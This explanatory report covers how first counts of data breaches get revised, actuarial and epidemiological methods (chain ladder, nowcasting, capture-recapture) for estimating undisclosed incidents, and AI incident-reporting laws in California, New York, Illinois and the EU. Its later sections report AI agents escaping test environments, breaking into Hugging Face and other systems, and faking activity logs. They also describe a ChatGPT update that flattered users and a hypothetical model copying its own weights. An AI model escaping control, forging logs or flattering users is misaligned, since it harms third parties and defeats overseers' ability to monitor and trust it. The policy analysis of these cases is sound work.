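Attackers' claims are the least reliable first figures, since a larger number helps them demand money. For example, Instructure, whose Canvas software schools use to manage courses, detected an attack on 29 April 2026, and the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have data on 275 million users. Wisconsin's breach listing repeated that number with the word "reportedly". According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, the confirmed total across all 15 public filings is about 18,400 people, and Instructure has not published its own total.

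Neither number is a good estimate. Only two of the filings state a count, although Instructure says more than 8,000 institutions use Canvas. The attackers' number is about nine times the 30 million or more users Instructure says it has, though old accounts could explain some of the gap. The true figure is probably between the two, and nobody can yet compute a revision ratio. Including the attackers' number raises Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's total for the first half of 2026 from about 68 million people, without the Instructure breach, to 343 million.

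The same group's claim about Carnival was much closer, at 8.7 million records against the company's 6.0 million people.

The table gathers the cases. They are a selection, so an average of the last column would mean nothing.

| Incident | First figure | Latest figure | Revision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare | 500 people (placeholder) | 192.7 million people | About 385,400 |
| Conduent, in HHS's register | 42,616 people | 62.2 million people | About 1,460 |
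| 23andMe | About 14,000 accounts | 6.9 million people | About 490, in different units |
| Okta | 134 customers | Nearly all customers | About 100 or more |
| Deepwater Horizon | 1,000 barrels a day | 62,000 barrels a day | 62 |
| Fukushima | Level 4 | Level 7 | Not defined |
| Marriott | Up to 500 million guests | 339 million records | About 0.68, in different units |
| Instructure | 275 million users (attackers' claim) | About 18,400 people confirmed | Not yet known |

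### How to read a first figure

First figures tend to be too low when a deadline arrives before the organization has finished counting, or when the reporting form or definition covers only some of the victims. They tend to be too high when the organization has to report an unconfirmed suspicion, when it counts records instead of people, or when the number comes from an attacker. The source of a figure and what it counts are therefore better clues than its size to whether it is too low or too high.

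Counts that come after a long review seem to change less. Equifax, the US credit bureau, took about six weeks from discovering its 2017 breach to announcing 143 million victims. Duo, a security news site, lists it among the companies that later found more victims, but the final figure was 147.9 million, 1.03 times the first. Harvard Pilgrim, a health insurer, raised its count for a 2023 ransomware attack by 106,601 in one update, or about 4%, to 2,967,396, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Ransomware Attack Affected at Least 2,967,000 Individuals*. These are only two cases, but the pattern makes sense because a company that takes longer to report has more time to count. A large revision after a quick disclosure is therefore not in itself evidence of bad faith.

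If the first figure is a placeholder, the sizes of similar incidents are a better guide than the number itself. The median healthcare hacking incident reported in July 2025 affected 5,137 people, and the mean was 109,620. The true median is probably a little higher, because July's figures include five placeholders. For a hospital that has just reported 501 people affected, a median estimate of several thousand is reasonable, with a small chance of a million or more.

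## Estimating how many incidents have not yet been disclosed

Counts of recent incidents are nearly always too low because companies have not yet disclosed some of them. Insurers and epidemiologists correct such counts by looking at how much the counts for earlier periods grew after the same amount of time had passed. This accounts only for incidents that will eventually become public. Methods that partly account for the rest need assumptions that are hard to check.

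### The reporting triangle

A reporting triangle is a table that sorts incidents by when they happened and how long they took to become public. The example below uses invented numbers to show what an analyst would see at the end of the fourth quarter. The counts are cumulative, so the 50 in the top row includes the 20 before it.

| Quarter of occurrence | Public by the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later |
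|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Second | 24 | 60 | 96 | |
| Third | 16 | 40 | | |
| Fourth | 18 | | | |

The blank cells are for dates still in the future. A chart of the latest count in each row (100, 96, 40, 18) would misleadingly show a collapse in incidents, because companies have had three more quarters to disclose the incidents in the top row than those in the bottom row. The column of 20, 24, 16 and 18 counts disclosures at the same age for every quarter, and it shows no collapse.

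Insurers have the same problem with accidents that customers haven't reported yet. Their usual solution is the chain-ladder method, which Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, calls probably the most popular method for this purpose, mainly because it is simple. It has three steps:

1. Take two neighbouring columns and add up only the rows that have a count in both. For the first two columns of counts, the sums are 20 + 24 + 16 = 60 and 50 + 60 + 40 = 150.
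2. Divide the later sum by the earlier one to get a growth factor. Here it is 150 / 60 = 2.5. The next two factors are 176 / 110 = 1.6 and 100 / 80 = 1.25.
3. Multiply the latest count in each row by all the growth it still has ahead of it.

| Quarter of occurrence | Public so far | Growth still to come | Estimated total | Not yet public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | None | 100 | 0 |
| Second | 96 | 1.25 | 120 | 24 |
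| Third | 40 | 1.6 × 1.25 = 2 | 80 | 40 |
| Fourth | 18 | 2.5 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 5 | 90 | 72 |

An estimated 390 incidents occurred, of which 254 are public. With the undisclosed incidents included, the fourth quarter looks slightly worse than the third. Avanzi and colleagues found a similar reversal in their state breach data, where raw counts fell after 2020 but corrected counts rose.

The example assumes that no incident takes longer than three extra quarters to become public, which is optimistic for data breaches. About a fifth of larger breaches take more than a year to reach a state register. If that were true here, all the estimated totals would be a quarter higher (1 / 0.8 = 1.25), and the fourth quarter's would be about 113. Insurers call this extra multiplier a tail factor, and Mack's *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* shows how to include it in the margin of error.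 Leaving it out can make the totals too low, a concern that Cooley, Hamill and colleagues (1993) raised about counts of new AIDS cases in the US in *The assumption of no long reporting delays may result in underestimates*.

### Dividing by the share already public

Multiplying by 5 is the same as dividing by 20%, so there is a more compact way to write the correction. Let F(t) be the share of eventually disclosed incidents that are public after time t. Then:

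**estimated total = disclosed so far / F(t)**

In the example, F is 20% at the end of the quarter in which the incidents happened, then 50%, 80% and 100% at the ends of the next three quarters. For the fourth quarter, the estimated total is 18 / 0.20 = 90 incidents.

Höhle and an der Heiden, in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, trace this formula to a 1994 paper by the statistician J. F. Lawless. Epidemiologists call this kind of correction nowcasting because it estimates the present, not the future. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, give a simple example: if 4 infections have been recorded for a recent day and 40% of cases are normally recorded by then, the expected total is 10. Their free software does the whole calculation, and it can borrow F(t) from another data set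 when there are too few cases to estimate it, as is likely with any new type of incident. The less the delays in the two data sets resemble each other, the less accurate the borrowed F(t) will be.

The formula fails when no incidents are public yet, because zero divided by any positive number is zero. Suppose five incidents happened last quarter and each independently had a 20% chance of being public by now. There is about a one in three chance that none of them is public, and the formula would then estimate that no incidents happened.

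Actuaries address this with the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, which takes the number of incidents expected in a normal quarter, estimates how many of those should still be undisclosed, and adds them to the incidents already public. The first three quarters in the example average 100 incidents, and 80% of the fourth quarter's incidents should still be undisclosed. With 18 public, the estimate is 18 + 80% of 100 = 98. With none public, it is 80. This is much steadier than multiplying by five, but it will respond slowly to a real surge or fall because most of the estimate comes from the assumed 100.

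### Why recent lags look too short

Estimating F(t) from the lags of all recorded disclosures understates how long disclosure takes, because of right truncation. The next table shows the effect for the 254 public incidents in the example.

| Time of disclosure | Incidents | Share of the 254 | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quarter | 78 | 31% | 20% |
| One quarter later | 90 | 35% | 30% |
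| Two quarters later | 66 | 26% | 30% |
| Three quarters later | 20 | 8% | 20% |

Incidents from all four quarters have had time to be disclosed in the quarter they occurred, but only those from the first have had time to be disclosed three quarters later. The pooled data therefore contain too many short lags, and the mean lag is 1.1 quarters instead of 1.5. This also makes the estimated count too low, because 18 divided by the pooled 31% gives about 59 incidents in the fourth quarter instead of 90.

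Lawless's correction starts with the longest lag and works backwards, using only the quarters old enough to show each lag:

- Of the 100 first-quarter incidents, 20 took three quarters. So 80% were public after two.
- Of the 176 incidents from the first two quarters that became public within two quarters, 66 (37.5%) took the full two. The share public after one quarter is therefore 62.5% of 80%, or 50%.
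- Of the 150 incidents from the first three quarters that became public within one quarter, 90 (60%) took the full quarter. That leaves 40% of 50%, or 20%, for the same quarter.

These are the same shares that the chain ladder gave.

The bias can be large in real data. Charniga and colleagues cite an early study of COVID-19 in which correcting for it raised the mean time from infection to symptoms from 3.49 to 4.69 days. The uncorrected figure would have supported a quarantine of 10 days instead of 14. They also cite work showing that the mean can be up to 50% too low when an epidemic is growing fast and the delays are long. Incident data should have the same bias when incidents are becoming more frequent.

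A simpler fix is to drop recent incidents and measure lags only on old ones. This is safe for measuring lags as long as they haven't changed, but it wastes information when counting recent incidents. In a comparison on norovirus cases in England, *An application of nowcasting methods* found that correcting the incomplete recent days worked better than discarding them and forecasting from the older data.

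### How far off the estimates can be

The estimate for the newest quarter is the one people most want, but it is also the least reliable. Each of the quarter's 18 public incidents counts as five, for an estimated total of 90. If there were 90 incidents and each had an independent 20% chance of being public, the number public could easily be anything from 11 to 25, which would give estimated totals from 55 to 125. That range assumes that the 20% is exactly right.

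Mack derived a standard error (the typical size of an estimate's error) for the chain ladder from how much the growth factors vary between rows. The invented triangle has identical factors in every row, so its standard error would be zero, which would not happen with real data. In one fairly regular set of insurance claims that Mack analyzed, the standard error for the newest year was 29% of the amount still to come. In a set of mortgage insurance claims, it was 133%. There the method had to multiply the newest year's claims by about 127, so a small chance variation in the early figures could completely change the estimate. For all years together, the standard errors were 13% and 26%.

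These figures account for random variation and for imprecisely estimated factors. Mack warns that they do not account for the chance that the model is wrong or that the future will differ from the past.

Testing the method on old data gives a better idea of the total error. An analyst goes back to an earlier date, hides everything disclosed since, makes the estimate and compares it with what later came out. Johnson and colleagues set their margins of error this way. Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, ran such a test on US data breaches, using a more elaborate model that lets delays change over time. ("IBNR" is insurers' shorthand for "incurred but not reported".) They publish the results in dollars, at a flat $4.35 million per breach, and dividing by that figure recovers the counts:

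| Month of breach | Known at the end of 2022 | Estimated total | Actual total within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 136 | 184 | 162 |
| October 2022 | 74 | 139 | 129 |
| November 2022 | 71 | 155 | 146 |
| December 2022 | 155 | About 265 | 272 |
| All of 2022 | 1,309 | 1,722 | 1,681 |

At the end of 2022, the raw count for the year was 22% too low, while the estimate was 2.4% too high. The monthly errors were larger but partly cancelled out. The "actual total" counts only breaches disclosed within about a year, because Xu and colleagues left out the slower ones.

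The rest of the paper is harder to rely on. It gives the sample as 859 breaches over six years, which can't be right if 2022 alone had 1,681. It also reports a root mean squared error (a measure that penalizes large misses) of 26.1 for the plain chain ladder and 7.2 for Mack's version. Mack's paper adds a margin of error to the chain ladder without changing the estimate, so the two should normally have the same error. The gap probably comes from a difference in how Xu and colleagues set up the two models.

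The chain ladder did worse in a long-run test on insurance payments. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (2026) applied it to US insurers' figures for 1988 to 1997 and compared the estimates with what the insurers paid over the next ten years. The median portfolio paid out 70% of the estimated amount. The paper suggests that conditions changed in the late 1990s, though its test can't distinguish such a change from chance.

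### When the past is a poor guide

The chain ladder assumes that new incidents will become public at the same pace as old ones, so a change in pace distorts the estimate. Suppose a new law takes effect in the fourth quarter and companies disclose 40% of that quarter's 90 incidents at once, instead of 20%. The method would still multiply the 36 disclosed incidents by five, giving an estimate of 180, twice the actual number.

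Reporting delays also changed during the German outbreak of dangerous *E. coli* infections that Höhle and an der Heiden studied. On 23 May 2011 the authorities asked local health offices to pass on suspected cases of the most serious complication directly, without the usual quality checks. Höhle and an der Heiden therefore had to build a model in which F(t) could shift on a given date.

Slower reporting causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. In the states that Avanzi and colleagues studied, the share of breaches reported in the quarter they occurred at least halved between 2017 and 2021. An analyst who applied the 2017 share to 2021 data would therefore have estimated half the true total or less.

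Even a temporary backlog of notices can distort an estimate. Indiana's attorney general received 24% fewer breach notices than expected in the last quarter of 2017, then 31% more than expected in the next. An estimate made at the end of 2017 would have been too low because of the backlog, regardless of the number of breaches.

One defence is to estimate F(t) from recent data only. Sangari and Dallal used a moving two-year window, but their corrections made with data to the end of 2017 were still too low for the most recent months, and those made a year later were mostly too high. Shorter windows follow changes faster but contain fewer incidents. *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997), a longer treatment of the method, includes a test for changes that affect all rows in the same calendar year.

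That paper also disputes the method's reputation for needing almost no assumptions. The method assumes, among other things, that the rows are independent of each other, and a single event that produces many filings breaks this assumption. Suppose intruders break into a software supplier in the fourth quarter and 30 of its clients file their own notices within weeks. The count rises from 18 to 48 and the estimate from 90 to 240, although the break-in accounts for only 30 extra filings. It is better to remove such a cluster, estimate the rest, and add the cluster back with a separate allowance for clients that have yet to file.

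Whether to count the cluster as one incident or 30 depends on the question. Avanzi and colleagues count every affected company, because an insurer may have to pay each one. An older Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data set listed the 2017 Sabre breach as a single event. Either choice is defensible, but the analyst has to use the same one in every row.

Companies' follow-up notices can also inflate the count, because state officials sometimes enter them as new breaches. Avanzi and colleagues therefore merged these notices into the original entries. The notices would also have falsely long lags if they were counted as new breaches.

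### Incidents that never become public

F(t) is a share only of the incidents that will eventually be disclosed. If companies had permanently hidden another 100 incidents in every quarter of the example, the triangle and the estimates would be the same. Data on disclosed incidents therefore cannot show what share of incidents is never disclosed.

Hidden incidents distort totals more than trends. If companies always hide half of their incidents, an estimated rise from 100 to 120 means a true rise from 200 to 240, and both are increases of 20%. Avanzi and colleagues rely on this argument, and they start each state's series only after reporting to the attorney general became mandatory. Trends that span a change in the law are much less reliable, as the jump in Australian notifications under mandatory reporting showed.

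#### Overlap between independent lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. The method, called capture and recapture, also works on lists of incidents. Suppose a regulator's register has 50 incidents for a year, a list compiled by journalists has 60, and 30 are on both. The register contains half of the journalists' incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, there were 100:

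**estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100**

The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, so about 20 are on neither.

The estimate depends on the lists being independent, which they seldom are. If the journalists copied ten of their incidents from the register and would not have found them otherwise, their own list has 50 entries, the real overlap is 20, and the estimate becomes 50 × 50 / 20 = 125. Serious incidents are also more likely to be on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate excludes incidents that neither list could have picked up.

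Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the analyst fails to recognize five of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 100 to 120. To merge several databases, Sangari and Dallal matched company names against a file of about 55 million US businesses and treated two entries as the same event if they involved the same company and were dated within a week of each other. The one-week limit seems sensible, but two databases could easily date the same long break-in more than a week apart. Entries in anonymous registers, such as Canada's for laboratory accidents, are even harder to match.

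Short lists make the estimate unstable. With lists of six and five incidents, an overlap of three gives an estimated total of 10, an overlap of two gives 15, and an overlap of one gives 30.

#### Anonymous surveys

A survey can find incidents that aren't on any list. Suppose 200 randomly chosen companies answer an anonymous questionnaire, 40 say they had a serious incident three years ago, and 10 of those say it became public. The never-disclosed share would be about 75%. The questions should cover incidents old enough that most late disclosures have already happened, or incidents that will be disclosed later will be counted as never disclosed.

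The result also assumes that people remember correctly, answer honestly, and agree on what counts as serious. Companies with something to hide may not reply, and nobody can report an incident that their company never noticed. In surveys of employees, several people may describe the same incident. Still, questionnaires have turned up cases that published sources missed, including some of the laboratory infections that Robert Pike counted in the 1970s.

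#### Later exposure by outsiders

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, used data from 2010 to 2015 to compare cyber-attacks that listed companies disclosed with ones they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack was discovered, against 0.7% for disclosed attacks. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies under-report, and that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks.

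If that is right, hidden incidents are worse on average than public ones, and an analyst who assumes they are the same average size will underestimate the damage. But share prices are indirect evidence, because they may have fallen in response to the concealment as well as the attack. The study also includes only the withheld attacks that outsiders found, and large attacks are probably harder to hide than small ones.

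The study can't show what share of incidents are never disclosed, because every attack in it eventually became public. Counting the incidents that a company withheld and outsiders later exposed gives a minimum for how many it withheld. Estimating the total requires a guess at how often outsiders expose withheld incidents. Exposure also takes time, so a recent year with no exposed cases is weak evidence that companies have become more open.

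Because so many assumptions are doubtful, the share of incidents that are never disclosed is best given as a range. To include these incidents, the analyst divides the estimated total by one minus that share. For the fourth quarter's estimated total of 90, an assumed share of 20% gives about 113 incidents, and 50% gives 180.

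## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and by when

No law in force in late 2026 requires AI developers in general to tell the public when a model does something dangerous. California and the EU require reports to a government office, and New York and Illinois will require them from January 2027. These laws cover a narrow set of events. Fischer and Presta explain in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that none of the known cases in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems has clearly met the state laws' definition of a reportable incident.

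US federal law leaves a similar gap. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a company that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behavior causes a data breach, matters to investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Time allowed | Who receives it | What the public sees |
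|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour reports an authority such as the police | Anonymous annual totals from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report on AI safety |
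| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | Developers' safety frameworks, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No public notice required |
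| EU AI Act, Article 73, postponed | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most severe cases | The authority of the country where it happened | No public notice required |

### California's definition of a critical safety incident

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

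1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
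3. The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Only deception can qualify without an injury or a catastrophe. The examples below are invented and apply the definition to particular cases.

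| Invented example | Critical safety incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Theft counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| An agent escapes its operator's control and shuts down hospital equipment, and a patient dies | Yes | Loss of control caused a death |
| A murderer kills three people with the help of a chatbot's advice | Probably not | There are far fewer than 50 victims, and nobody lost control of the model |
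| Agents break into a company and copy its files, which costs it $10 million | Not unless they also deceived their developer | Nobody was hurt, and the loss is far below $1 billion |
| During routine coding work, a model forges its log to hide that it disabled a safeguard | Possibly | It depends on whether this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model does the same in a test of whether it would | No | The law excludes such evaluations |

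The law doesn't define "loss of control" or specify how to measure an increase in risk. The developer judges whether an incident meets these criteria, and the 15 days run from when it discovers the incident. As with vehicle defects, a company that is slow to conclude that an event qualifies could still appear to have reported on time.

Checking the deadline will also be difficult for the state. A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not the discovery date, from which the deadline is counted. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to, so the state's first figures may never be updated. A listed company, by contrast, must amend an incomplete SEC filing.

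Developers submit reports through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed since its previous summary. The summary is anonymized and aggregated, and leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because the date of the office's review determines which summary includes an incident, a December incident may appear a year later than one from November.

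### New York and Illinois

New York's deadline is shorter than California's and can start running earlier. Developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). The New York test gives an auditor more evidence to use, because internal messages can show when staff knew the facts even if no executive had concluded that an incident had occurred.

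An earlier version of the New York bill had a much broader definition of a reportable incident. It would have covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model's theft or escape, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*. The enacted law uses essentially California's definition, so New York's shorter deadline applies to the same few events. Developers in New York face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's cap is $1 million per violation. The new New York office that receives the reports will publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

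Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, with penalties that match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The 24-hour limit applies when there may be an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm (Developments Today, *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*). Outside audits of large developers begin in January 2028, a year after the reporting duty (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). These audits could reveal incidents that a developer should have reported.

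### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the California law because its duties for the most capable general-purpose models apply above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, according to TechStory. Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

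The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets the number of days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
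| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This is an advantage over California's rules, which make amendments optional. But the reporting period doesn't start until the developer knows that its model is responsible, which may be after a victim notices the attack.

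Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, according to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide. They may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. An amendment to the Act has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* still gives the old starting date of August 2026.

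### Voluntary promises

In September 2026 OpenAI set reporting targets of six and twelve business days. Without public holidays, these are 8 to 10 and 16 to 18 calendar days, so even the shorter target is much longer than New York's 72-hour deadline. A voluntary target can still be useful because it can apply to incidents that no legal definition covers.

In the same month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to Fischer and Presta, the signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits, which does not amount to a promise to report incidents by a deadline. No regulator can fine a company just for missing a voluntary target, but the US Federal Trade Commission could act if a company misled people about safety, for example by concealing a known weakness.

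### Whether the 2026 break-ins had to be reported

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests.

#### The dispute in California

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a legislative hearing that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the hack caused no death, injury or catastrophe, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

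The argument about evaluations is doubtful. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to an outside investigation that Mission Local describes. If they did so to mislead OpenAI, the case might qualify as deception. It is harder to say whether the incident demonstrated *materially* increased catastrophic risk. Breaking into another company unprompted is some evidence of that, but stealing the answers to a test is far less harmful than causing $1 billion in damage.

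Critics think an AI safety law should cover a case like this. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his that the governor vetoed would have covered the incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already warned that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

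The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow definition. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law's purpose is not to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. Wiener criticised the veto but told KQED that he still considers the law strong. The governor's office said the state had designed the law to be updated as threats change. That is a weak defence of the incident definition, because the annual review that SB 53 requires covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but need not consider what counts as an incident.

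Another argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one could produce more trivial reports than officials can handle. The Canadian laboratory regulator already sorts out many false alarms each year, which suggests that this risk is manageable when few organizations have to report. But AI developers run far more tests than laboratories have accidents, so a broader definition would need some way to filter out trivial reports.

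OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The change would cover the Hugging Face hack, but probably not another case that KQED mentions, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Next Web reported that the request came in the last days of the legislative session. Three months later, Fischer and Presta still described California's definition as narrow.

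#### The EU AI Office's investigation

The EU dispute is over what counts as a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta say the Hugging Face hack arguably caused none of these. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office anyway, and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

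A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on the RubyGems incident, which was discovered later (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The first contact in the July cases was also informal. According to Euronext, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before they became public. Regulators can therefore know about an incident without a formal report from which to measure a lag.

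The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Later that month the Commission took its first regulatory step under the Act by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

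Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Fischer and Presta all call this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Its spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales.

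The Act exempts research, and the companies may argue that the exemption covers their tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then penalize a company for how it ran its tests even if no incident report was due, so a fine would not necessarily settle what counts as a serious incident.

### How a developer can meet every deadline in silence

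Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that one of its models, during ordinary internal work, forged its logs and copied its own weights to an outside server. The developer immediately concludes that this is a critical safety incident. It has signed the EU code and is not listed on a stock exchange. No personal data has leaked, and nobody's life is in danger.

| Deadline | Who must have a report |
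|---|---|
| 4 March 2027 | New York and Illinois |
| 6 March 2027 | The EU's AI Office |
| 16 March 2027 | California |

The developer meets all three deadlines and tells nobody else. Data breach laws don't apply, and neither does the SEC's rule on material incidents. California may first mention the incident about ten months after its discovery, as part of an anonymous total in the state's annual summary for 2028. An auditor would record a lag of 15 days or less for every regulator, but the public might never be able to connect the incident with the company.

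An incident the public knows about can also be missing from the official record. California's first summary could omit the OpenAI hack, one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026, because state officials decided it fell below the reporting threshold.

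## How long AI developers have taken to disclose incidents

OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face ten days after it began and one day after the company says it linked the break-in to its agents. A team at OpenAI had noticed related behavior about eight weeks earlier. For other AI incidents with known dates, the lag has ranged from a few days to about six months, with too few cases for a useful median.

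The table lists cases from 2025 and 2026 with at least some dates. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts used here.

| Incident | Happened | First internal sign | Discovered | Victims or authorities told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update flatters users | 25 April 2025 | Before release | By 28 April | – | Within days, by users |
| Hackers use Claude for espionage | – | Mid-September 2025 | Mid-September | Over about ten days | 13 November 2025, by Anthropic |
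| OpenAI agents reach the internet from a training run | 26 May 2026 | About 26 May | – | – | 5 August in outline, 26 August in detail, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents take control of an internal service | 26 June 2026 | 27 June | 5 July | 6 July (the software's maker) | By 26 August, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
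| Claude model targets a real software project in a UK government test | July 2026 | – | – | – | October 2026, by the UK AI Security Institute |
| Six cases of unexpected behavior at OpenAI | – | March to September 2026 | – | – | 16 September 2026, by OpenAI |
| At least 80 losses of control at OpenAI (alleged) | By November 2026 | – | – | California's attorney general, by November | 16 November 2026, by the attorney general |

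The problem with the ChatGPT update became public quickly because users could see it. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that the chatbot agreed with almost anything. The company later acknowledged that, before the release, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off.

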